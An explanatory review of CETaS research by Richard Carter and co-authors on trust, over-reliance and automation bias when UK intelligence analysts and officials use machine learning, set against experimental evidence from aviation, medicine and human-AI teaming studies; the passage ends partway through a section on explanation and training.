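# Richard Carter's CETaS research on trust and automation bias in intelligence analysis

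## What did Richard Carter and his co-authors study, and how?

Richard J. Carter is a computer scientist who has co-written two reports on how far people in UK intelligence should trust machine learning, software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Both reports concern human-machine teaming, which means dividing a task between a person and a computer system. In intelligence, a program might sort more messages and documents than anyone could read, while an analyst decides what the results mean. Analysts who trust the program too readily will pass its mistakes on to government. If they trust it too little, they will throw away good evidence or spend so long checking that the program saves no time.

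The reports came from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national body for research on data science and AI. The centre's stated mission is to inform UK security policy through research on new technology. Carter was a senior visiting fellow and strategy adviser there when the later report appeared in April 2024. He had spent most of the previous 25 years in defence and security, with spells in the video games industry and at the University of Newcastle, where he co-founded a nanotechnology centre. He was also the founder and chief executive of Tulpa Ltd, a human-machine teaming company.

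Carter therefore had a commercial interest in the subject, since a firm in that business stands to gain if government does more of it. This justifies examining the evidence closely but does not in itself cast doubt on it. He was one of three authors in 2022 and one of four in 2024, and the findings are the teams' joint work.

### The reports of 2022 and 2024

*Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, which Anna Knack, Carter and Alexander Babuta published in December 2022, examines the requirements for developing intelligence analysts' trust in machine learning systems. According to UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, the team saw a use for machine learning in triage, or deciding which of a vast number of items an analyst should look at first. Knack, the lead author, said one difficulty was deciding how much technical information about a model's performance to show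 its users so that they "maintain the appropriate level of trust in the system".

UKAuthority describes the team's method only as consultations with stakeholders. Neither its account nor the later report's references to the 2022 work give a sample size or identify who commissioned the research, so readers cannot judge from them how well the people consulted represent UK analysts in general.

Carter then wrote *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) with Megan Hughes, Amy Harland and Babuta. This time the main concern was the people who read analysts' work. An all-source analyst combines secret and open sources into one assessment for government. A strategic decision-maker is a minister or senior official, such as a permanent secretary or the Foreign Secretary at a National Security Council meeting, who uses that assessment to make decisions such as whether to authorise military activity.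 Hughes and colleagues asked how analysts should tell these decision-makers about "AI-enriched intelligence", their term for intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine learning, including large language models (the systems behind chatbots).

They also asked narrower questions about when a decision-maker needs to know that AI played any part, at what point in the reporting chain this stops mattering, and how analysts should describe the reliability and limits of AI-assisted material. Other questions covered how to educate decision-makers to use this material and what extra governance or training might be needed.

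Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several key judgements by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which gives ministers the government's agreed assessments, did not reflect the limits of the evidence. Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report on the Iraq war stressed that decision-makers must understand how robust the evidence is. UK assessment bodies have since adopted common standards for rigour and clarity, and a fixed vocabulary for stating how likely a judgement is and how confident the analyst is in it. Hughes and colleagues wanted to know whether those practices are still enough when some of the evidence comes from a model whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

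GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces all-source assessments, commissioned the 2024 work. The government's notice of the publication, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, confirms this and calls CETaS independent, and the report states that its views are the authors' own. But the study had close ties to government. GCHQ's director co-signed the foreword, which argues that the agency must continue to exploit AI. Harland was a senior diplomat then working on digital transformation at the Foreign Office, and was interested in AI adoption. In July 2023, while the research was under way, Carter also co-wrote a CETaS article with GCHQ's chief data scientist on what language models could do for analysts. Such ties are useful in a secret field, because outsiders would struggle to get the interviews. They also mean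 that the people who paid for the study, and some of those who wrote it, already wanted intelligence bodies to use AI.

### How the 2024 study worked

The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. It began with a systematic review of academic and grey literature (reports that appear outside journals) on trust in AI, and a few experts from universities and industry added their views.

Thirty people then took part in focus groups and semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has set topics but can follow up freely. They were intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials from the intelligence agencies and assessment bodies across government. Hughes and colleagues do not say how many came from each group. Many points in the report are supported only by a footnote to a single interview from August 2023, which is decent evidence that someone inside the system holds a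 view but doesn't reliably show how many colleagues share it.

The last part was a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which participants decide what to do in an invented scenario. Sixteen senior officials from several departments and agencies took part in January 2024, and the theme was election security. The officials received assessments that supposedly drew on AI-enriched intelligence, and the discussion focused on outputs from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The researchers invented the classifier and its outputs but kept the system technically plausible. They mainly wanted to find out how much technical detail officials need before they will trust such material in a high-stakes decision. A technical expert was in the room to answer questions.

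Hughes and colleagues give one caveat about the exercise, which is that people may behave differently when they know someone is observing them (the Hawthorne effect). They do not say how this might have affected the results. A reasonable guess is that it made officials more cautious, since an official in front of researchers, colleagues and a technical expert has good reason to ask searching questions about a model, and perhaps less reason to do so when tired and with a lot left to read.

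The sixteen officials talked as a group, and those with technical knowledge led the conversation so much that others dropped out of parts of it. The result was therefore closer to one group discussion than to sixteen separate judgements. The report describes no comparison group that received the same intelligence from, say, a human source, so any claim that officials treated AI differently rests on what they and the researchers knew of normal practice. The exercise also covered only one scenario and one kind of system.

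The study also covers only part of the intelligence cycle, in which officials set requirements, agencies collect material, analysts assess it, and finished assessments go out to readers. AI may be used during collection or analysis, but the study deals with analysis and what happens after it. It excludes operational and tactical decisions, intelligence from allies, the use of AI-enriched intelligence to justify warrants or investigations, and deliberate attacks on the AI systems. Because the report is unclassified, it also omits how much AI the assessment bodies were already using.

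### Trust, reliance and automation bias

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean both what people think of a machine and what they do with it, but research on the subject needs to distinguish the two. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will do its job when one cannot be certain that it will. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output. The two often go together, but not always. An analyst may distrust a translation program and still use it because nobody on the shift reads the language. Another may trust the same program but retranslate everything by hand because the rules require it.

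Trust can also shift for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Trustable AI*, an article on naval intelligence from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), lists reliability, freedom from false alarms and people's fear that the system will take their jobs among the factors in trust. An analyst worried about redundancy could therefore rate a good model as less trustworthy.

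Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. A model that identifies vehicles in clear daylight images nearly every time may do badly at dusk, and an analyst who still trusts it just as much then is no longer calibrated. Knack's "appropriate level of trust" seems to be the same idea.

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output when it is right. Hughes and colleagues give an example close to each. In one, an early AI-enriched report predicting an imminent attack keeps influencing how decision-makers see the threat after human analysts have suggested that the risk is lower. In the other, decision-makers disregard a system's output because a different AI system has recently failed in public. The first is over-reliance only if the report is wrong, and the second is under-reliance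 only if the disregarded output is right, so counting either error requires knowing the right answer. The tabletop exercise used made-up outputs and included no such count, so it could show what officials were willing to trust but not whether they were right.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose a program flags intercepted messages that look threatening. It flags a joke between friends, and the analyst reports a threat without reading the rest of the conversation, which would have made the joke obvious. This is an error of commission, because the analyst acted on a wrong output. If the program fails to flag a real plot and the analyst therefore never opens the message, that is an error of omission. Omissions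 are probably harder to notice in triage, where the program is meant to spare people from reading most of the material.

Automation bias overlaps with over-reliance, but automation bias is a habit, while over-reliance is an outcome on a particular item. A careful analyst can over-rely without automation bias if they check a wrong output against other evidence and accept it because that evidence is misleading too. An analyst who never checks the system's outputs has the bias but makes no errors as long as the system is right.

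### Why catching errors can lower accuracy

In an invented example, a system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Two analysts see its answers and can accept or reject each one. Because the questions are yes/no, rejecting an answer always corrects it if it was wrong and introduces a mistake if it was right.

Analyst A accepts all 100 outputs. Analyst B is more sceptical and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong outputs, but also 20 of the 80 right ones.

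| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Right outputs rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (over-reliance) | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Final answers correct | 80 | 70 |

B halves the over-reliance but is ten percentage points less accurate than an analyst who accepts every output. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so even a modest rate of mistaken rejections outweighs the gains. If the system is right with probability p, and the analyst rejects a share h of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones, the analyst's accuracy is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h. This exceeds p, the accuracy from accepting everything, only when h/f is greater than p/(1 − p). For an 80 per cent system, the analyst must therefore be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. B is only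 twice as likely, rejecting half the wrong outputs and a quarter of the right ones.

The same scepticism would help with a worse system. If the system were right on only 60 questions in 100, B's rates would give 65 correct answers and A's would give 60. With a system that is right 95 times in 100, B would get only about 74. So nobody can tell whether B is too suspicious without knowing how accurate the system is, and B would have to adjust each time the system improved.

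Calibrated trust is not enough on its own, either. Imagine a third analyst who knows that the system is right 80 per cent of the time and therefore rejects one output in five at random. On average, 16 of those 20 rejected outputs are right and 4 are wrong, so the score drops to 68. This analyst's trust is perfectly calibrated, but the result is worse than B's. Knowing a system's overall error rate helps only a little. An analyst needs some way of telling which outputs are wrong, and without that the most accurate policy on this task is to accept them all.

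Accuracy may be the wrong measure, though. Suppose each question is whether a message contains a threat, and all 20 of the system's errors are threats that it marked as harmless. Suppose also that the 20 correct outputs B rejected were all for harmless messages. Then A misses 20 threats, while B misses 10 and raises 20 false alarms. If missing a threat is more than twice as bad as raising a false alarm, B is the better analyst despite the lower score.

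## What did the reports find about too much and too little trust?

Knack, Carter and Babuta concluded in 2022 that machine learning was likely to help analysts most with processing, triaging and prioritising large volumes of data, and Hughes and colleagues repeated this finding in 2024. In remarks published by UKAuthority, Knack said analysts can act sooner when a program filters out irrelevant material. Analysts save this time by not reading what the program filters out, so even this fairly modest use requires a good deal of trust.

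Knack wanted analysts to have an appropriate level of trust in a model, which depends on the situation and isn't always the highest possible. Knack, Carter and Babuta found that analysts' treatment of a model's output varies with the context, including how urgent the task is and how well the model has performed for them before. In an emergency, an analyst might pass on an output that they would query if they had more time. The team also suggested that a good system might argue with analysts a little to make them examine their own assumptions.

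### Accepting too much

Hughes and colleagues worry that analysts may come to see a system as infallible because of its computing power, and so stop challenging it. Opacity makes this worse, since an analyst who cannot see how a system reached its answer has little basis for challenging it. They put the point conditionally, cite no interview or experiment for it, and do not report having seen it happen, so it is best read as a plausible risk.

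Opacity can also hide an error that grows. Suppose a model wrongly associates one port with smuggling. Collectors then gather more material from that port, and some of it mentions smuggling, as material from any port would. The model counts the new material as evidence and reports higher confidence. Hughes and colleagues describe this kind of feedback loop in general terms. An analyst would see the confidence score rise but could not tell that accuracy had not improved.

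Hughes and colleagues cite research by Vela and colleagues (2022) in which machine learning models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases, as the data they were used on drifted away from their training data. An analyst who correctly judged how far to trust a model in its first month could therefore be over-relying on it a year later without having changed any habits.

Hughes and colleagues warn that checking outputs by hand, the obvious remedy, could use up the time saved. They cite a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year, but do not say whether that figure allows for checking. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, calls Deloitte's report "somewhat ebullient and optimistic".

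In an invented example, a program flags 60 of 5,000 messages, and each takes 20 minutes to corroborate. Checking them all would take 20 hours, which is slow but possible. To find out whether the program missed anything, analysts would have to read the other 4,940, which is the work it was meant to save them. If it missed one message about a plot, a random sample of 200 unflagged messages would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including it. Hughes and colleagues have a related worry about triage, which they compare to searching one haystack repeatedly while ignoring the rest of the field. A program tuned to familiar patterns will keep finding familiar threats, and those successes may reassure the people using it.

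In *Large language models and intelligence analysis* (2024), GCHQ chief data scientist Adam C and Carter warned that when a user has less knowledge of a subject than the model contains, the user may accept answers that are convincing but false. They did not expect anyone to trust language models with finished intelligence reports for the foreseeable future. They thought the models might help with early drafts, much as "an extremely junior analyst" would, with supervision and substantial revision.

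The comparison assumes that the supervisor knows more than the junior. But Adam C and Carter also hoped for models that could extract facts from enormous collections of text, and an analyst would ask such a model because they don't know the answer. Hughes and colleagues noticed the same weakness. They wrote that judging whether an output is relevant depends on the analyst having better knowledge of the subject than the model, which "may not always be guaranteed".

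Adam C and Carter judged the models of 2023 and early 2024, the period of GPT-4. Models have since become far more capable, so fewer users can assume that they know more than the model, which makes the remaining errors harder to spot. Experience with one model also may not carry over to another. An analyst used to a model that signals uncertainty would be wrong to give the same trust to one that guesses.

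### Three biases, and one missing from the table

Hughes and colleagues set out how AI could strengthen three well-known biases in human judgement. Their table runs roughly as follows.

| Bias | What people do | How AI could strengthen it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Favour information that fits what they already believe | A tool quickly returns the expected answer, so people look no further; old beliefs also enter through training data and users' feedback | A system trained on past military intelligence repeats old assessments and misjudges the present threat |
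| Anchoring | Lean too heavily on the first piece of information | The first AI-derived finding outweighs later human analysis | An early AI report of an imminent attack colours decision-makers' view after analysts suggest a lower risk |
| Availability | Give more weight to what comes easily to mind | News about AI shifts people's trust in unrelated systems | Decision-makers disregard one system because a different one has failed publicly |

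The example for confirmation bias is more about the model's outputs than the analyst's behaviour. Feedback shows the analyst's role more clearly. If analysts give good ratings to answers they already agreed with, and developers use those ratings to adjust the model, its answers will match the analysts' views more often. Ellison adds that analysts tend to check outputs less carefully when they match expectations, and so may miss errors of method, deliberate deception or patterns that arose by chance. He argues this from general principles and gives no measurements.

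Confirmation bias could also produce under-reliance, though the table does not include this. An analyst convinced that a border is quiet may dismiss a system's correct warning after accepting its reports of no activity all month. Availability bias can also work in either direction, since a widely reported success may raise trust in a poor system.

The table does not include automation bias, although Hughes and colleagues describe the behaviour in their passage on analysts who think a system is infallible. This matters because the biases have different remedies. Showing decision-makers the human assessment first should help with anchoring, but it would help much less with someone who defers to a machine no matter when its answer arrives. None of the three examples involves an error of omission.

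### Officials' caution in the exercise

The officials in the 2024 tabletop exercise leaned towards too little trust. Hughes and colleagues report that the officials scrutinised AI-enriched intelligence much more than is typical for other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for further evidence that a person could follow, from open or secret sources. A minority wanted technical detail, such as the system's past use, its test results and how it was trained. One official who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Another said they could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance" about the model.

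Officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. They thought an AI-enriched report could start an investigation or guide the search for more information, but could not justify high-stakes action by itself.

This seems sensible. Suppose a classifier flags 3,000 accounts that are all posting the same false polling date. Staff can confirm this by reading the posts. It is much harder to infer from a pattern in the posts who organised them, and whether the organisers wanted to change the result or just cause trouble. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, similarly distinguishes puzzles, which have answers that analysts can check, from mysteries, which depend on human behaviour and may have no definite answer. Calibrated trust would mean trusting a system less on mysteries.

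It is also unclear whether the extra scrutiny was excessive, because decision-makers usually apply so little. Hughes and colleagues explain that they are short of time, trust the existing checks on intelligence and normally take an assessment's confidence ratings at face value. Even a few questions about a model would therefore be more scrutiny than usual.

The exercise could not measure under-reliance because its outputs were made up. Officials said what they would want before acting, but people may ask for more in a discussion than they would wait for during a crisis.

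We also can't infer much about analysts from senior officials' reactions. A senior official reads finished assessments that analysts have vetted, while an analyst using a triage tool might deal with hundreds of raw outputs in a shift. Officials could easily be too wary of AI while analysts in the same government trust it too much. The team did interview analysts, but interviews record what people think they do, which may differ from what they actually do.

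Some of the caution may also have spread from person to person. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work (2022)* examined real incidents where people gained or lost trust. It found that trust in an AI system is often affected by other people's dealings with it, including those of its developers and the users of its outputs. In the exercise, a few sceptics among the officials who led the discussion could have made everyone else more cautious.

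Better evidence would be hard to get because few analysts are free to take part in experiments, which can leave too little data for statistical significance, and because in real work nobody can usually tell what would have happened if the analysts had decided differently. Dstl's researchers tried experiments on AI in intelligence work and found them less helpful than they had hoped. They distinguish measures of performance, such as accuracy and speed, from subjective measures, such as whether analysts say they trust the system.

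Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes more common in daily life. They may be right, but using a chatbot at home teaches an official almost nothing about how well a classifier detects election interference. Less scrutiny would be an improvement only if the particular system had proved reliable. The 2024 recommendations include training to "build their trust", a less careful aim than the appropriate level of trust Knack described, although one of the 2024 research questions is about appropriate trust.

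### The risk of not using AI

Hughes and colleagues also see a danger in not using AI. UK standards require intelligence assessments to be comprehensive, but analysts already face more data than they can read, and time pressure makes them limit their search to the sources that seem most relevant. The researchers argue that if AI can find patterns and connections analysts would otherwise miss, choosing not to use it breaches the standard. One interviewee warned that this choice could lead to "intelligence failure". In *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, the government repeated the conclusion that leaving AI unused could undermine the value of assessments.

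Hughes and colleagues say in the body of the report that refusing AI breaches the standard if someone can demonstrate that it provides insights beyond those of other methods. They omit this condition from the executive summary and conclusion. It matters because a tool that produces mostly noise does not make an assessment more comprehensive, and a badly tuned one can narrow the search, as their own haystack comparison shows. The same standards also require work to be rigorous, objective and auditable, which counts against a system that nobody can inspect.

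The argument is also about whether organisations adopt AI, which is separate from whether analysts accept its outputs. An agency could nominally meet the standard by running a program over everything it collects, yet still have a serious under-reliance problem because its analysts reject half of the correct warnings.

Hughes and colleagues make a broader case for using AI, arguing that statistical tools reliably improve human decisions across many fields. They cite research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. Much of that research compares a person's judgement with a formula's, and the formulas do well. This is a good reason to take a model's output seriously, but it does not show that a person who can overrule the formula will do at least as well as the formula alone.

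Officials' demand for corroboration is hard to reconcile with the case for comprehensiveness. Much of AI's appeal is that it could find patterns too complex for people to see, and other sources are least likely to confirm those findings. Hughes and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that opaque systems may be valuable earlier in the process, before anything reaches a decision-maker. Collectors could then use a model's finding to decide where to look for evidence that people can interpret. Sometimes they will find nothing, and Hughes and colleagues offer no rule for deciding whether the model was wrong or the search was poor.

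## Do experiments on automation bias support the reports?

Hughes and colleagues worried that analysts may stop challenging a system they think infallible, but they cited no experiment. Psychologists had been running experiments on this since the 1990s, mostly with flight simulators, and found that people commonly stop challenging automated systems, even ones they don't think are infallible.

### Following a faulty aid

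Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simple simulator with and without a computer aid that monitored the instruments and gave them instructions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates, half of them with the computer aid, each flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

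The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of these 100 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. The students who had the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught every error by checking them.

Students with the aid often didn't look, or looked and followed the aid anyway. They missed 41 per cent of the events the aid didn't flag, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of them. They followed 65 per cent of the aid's wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided figure for wrong instructions is the total minus the other unaided figures.

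| What the aid did | Events | Correct, with aid | Correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the total score, because the students gained about 11 correct responses when it was right and lost about six when it was wrong. The abstract of the 1999 article describes the unaided students as outperforming those with the aid, but in the NASA figures they did so only on the events where the aid failed.

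A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The students made up for nearly half of its 12 failures but missed about five events that it had correctly pointed out, so their own judgement added less than one point.

The participants also underestimated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, but they guessed on average that it announced about 81 per cent, and they still relied on it too much. So when analysts say in a survey that they are wary of a tool, an agency cannot take that as evidence that they check its output.

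Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would confirm a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Interviews like those used for the 2024 report would have recorded what the pilots said but missed how they behaved.

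A colleague's presence may not protect an analyst from automation bias. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew either alone or in pairs, and both members of a pair had orders to monitor the instruments. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students flying alone. The comparison with analysts is loose, though, because a reviewer in an assessment body usually reads a draft afterwards and is not busy with the same screen.

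### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained the errors in terms of attention. They found that complacency, meaning lax monitoring of an automated system, appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

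In Skitka's simulator, the joystick task never stopped, so every glance at a gauge took attention away from it, and most glances only confirmed what the aid had already indicated. A person who checks every output of a system that is right 94 per cent of the time finds an error about once in 17 checks. At 99 per cent, it is once in 100. As the system's record improves, each check seems less worthwhile, and busy people have the most reason to skip it. An analyst with a good triage tool, a long queue and a deadline is in this position. Knack, Carter and Babuta found that urgency changes how analysts treat a model's output, which fits this explanation.

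Workload doesn't fully explain the errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Skitka also distinguished people who never look for conflicting evidence from people who see it and discount it. Designers could help the first group by putting the conflicting evidence on the same screen, but that would do little for the second.

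### Professionals and newer systems

These experiments used simple rule-following aids. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) noted in *Trusted Partners*, a study of military human-machine teaming, that much of the research on trust concerned this older kind of automation, and notably less concerned AI. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and still described research on modern AI at work as limited.

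The best recent figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

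That is a very large effect, and it occurred among people doing their own job. But the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI product, and they made nearly a third of the later ones wrong. The experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a working system misleads them.

Other medical studies found lower rates. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites another in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6 per cent of cases. The 6 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 65 per cent in Skitka's experiment, because it is a share of all cases, including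 those where the computer was right, while Skitka's figure is a share of wrong instructions only. If a system is seldom wrong, its users can believe everything it produces and still rarely switch from a right decision to a wrong one.

Language models seem to have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. This extends the older finding to the kind of system Adam C and Carter discussed. The trial does not settle whether fluent prose makes people defer more than a warning light does. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls that plausible but untested in the studies it covers.

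So the experiments support the concern about over-reliance in the 2024 report, and give better grounds for it than the report did. They are weaker evidence of how large the problem is in intelligence work, because none of them tested analysts.

### Rejecting advice that is right

People also reject good systems. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

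This is closely relevant to the officials' caution in the 2024 exercise. Some of that caution could remain even if officials had good evidence of a model's performance, because the evidence would include its mistakes. A test report showing 90 per cent accuracy also tells officials that the model fails one time in ten, and they rarely see a figure like that for a human source.

People may object to algorithms partly because they lose control. In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An analyst might likewise accept a threat score more readily if allowed to adjust it by a few points, though the adjusted score might not be more accurate.

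Overconfidence is another possible cause of under-reliance. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and were especially prone to false positives. Friedman wasn't studying AI, but it is reasonable to infer that people who are too sure of their own views will too often overrule a system that disagrees.

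### Incidents from intelligence work

The study closest to the reports' subject is *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, by the American human-factors researchers Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper. They collected 30 incidents by asking people from the US military and intelligence agencies to describe a real event that made them gain or lose trust in an AI system. Explainability and the system's performance were the most common factors, and most incidents involved more than one.

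CIMSEC published an early batch of nine stories from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. Explainability was a factor in eight of the nine. Errors or false alarms were a factor in three of the five stories about losing trust. A colleague's recommendation helped in two of the four stories about gaining trust, but was not a factor in any of the stories about losing it.

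One of the incidents is a clear case of over-reliance on software. A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aircraft, and the officer in charge nearly put the ship on alert before realising that the aircraft could not be there. The sailor didn't know that the software was set to label every contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. Afterwards the officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section. The section took nearly half the deployment to win back that trust, and the sailor became afraid to make firm calls.

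Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, went back to the 30 incidents to see how other people affected a user's trust. He counted 27 such effects, 17 of which arose before the person had used the system. In ten of those 17, the user cared whether people who did the job had helped design the tool. In the other seven, the user cared who had labelled or entered the data.

Several of these incidents match particular warnings by Hughes and colleagues. In one, human analysts needed a month or more to reach their own answer, by which time people had "already latched on to the AI output" and the analysts had to tell them it was wrong. Hughes and colleagues had warned that AI could cause this kind of anchoring. In another, a participant complained that specialists who worked with the AI could no longer spot its errors because they no longer had to think critically about the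 task. Analysts at another organisation made the opposite mistake, judging an output inaccurate when it turned out to be right.

Thirty stories cannot show how common these experiences are, because each participant chose one memorable event, and people remember dramatic failures better than months of routine use. The stories also explain why trust rose or fell, but they don't establish whether it should have. A user quoted in guidance from MITRE (2024), a US research organisation, would trust a system more if its interface looked "pretty sleek", even though that would not make it more accurate.

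### How one workforce can make both errors

In the simplest case, an analyst accepts a tool's output for months, sees it make an embarrassing mistake and then ignores the tool. *Algorithm Aversion* describes the rejection after the mistake, and the attention research explains the earlier acceptance.

The two errors can also happen together, because some failures are easier to see than others. Suppose a triage program flags 60 messages a day and 50 are harmless. Analysts see all 50 false alarms and soon start skimming the alerts, including the ten that matter. They never see the messages the program wrongly left out, so nothing prompts them to check the unflagged ones. They now rely too little on the program when it flags a message and too much when it doesn't. Raising or lowering their general trust in the program would not fix both errors.

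People's expectations can also affect which outputs they accept. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* cites research on "selective adherence", in which decision-makers follow an algorithm when its predictions match stereotypes. If two analysts with opposite views of a group used the same system, one could therefore accept outputs that the other rejected.

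Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, likewise argue that trust in AI takes more than one form and varies between systems, people and contexts. The average level of trust across a whole government might therefore look appropriate even if one group trusts AI too much and another too little.

### Do statistical tools improve human decisions?

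Hughes and colleagues claim that statistical tools reliably improve human decisions, but the research behind this claim mostly compares formulas with people. The claim still needs to be tested on people who use such a tool and can overrule it.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each of the 370 resulting effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

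People with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, for tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Tasks where they created something, such as a text or image, showed a gain of 0.19, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

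The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. Adding a person to an AI that was already better than people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks.

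| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the bird images, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images. On the hotel reviews, they changed more of its right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. The two invented analysts described earlier needed this ability, and knowing overall accuracy could not give it to them.

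The 2024 report's claim is therefore right on average if "improve" means better than an unaided person. That is a fair standard for intelligence, where a human has to answer for the assessment and can't leave the decision to a machine. "Reliably" is too strong, because the results varied enormously between experiments. The claim is also no evidence that an analyst's review will improve a good model's output. Because models are much more capable than in 2023, cases like the hotel reviews, where the person does worse than the model, are probably more common now.

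It is less clear what the average means for triage. Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that people and AI could each do alone, whereas no team of analysts can read everything an agency collects. In over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is closer to what the CETaS reports mean by human-machine teaming. Those three showed a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two alone, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

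## Do explanations, training and experience correct misplaced trust?

Both CETaS teams expected better explanations and training to help people trust machine learning to the right degree. In experiments, explanations have mostly led people to accept more of a system's advice, including its mistakes. Making people think before they see the advice reduces that problem, though users tend not to like it. There is less evidence on training, and some of it suggests that people who know a little about AI over-rely on it more than people who know nothing.

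### What the reports recommend on explanation

Knack, Carter and Babuta found that technical explanations of machine learning focused on mathematics, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*. They recommended fitting each explanation to its reader, since a data scientist needs a different explanation than an analyst or an oversight body does. They also wanted data scientists on hand to help and a standard vocabulary for machine learning. They recommended that analysts help prototype and test the models and their screens, and that developers design both from the start to fit analysts' existing tools.

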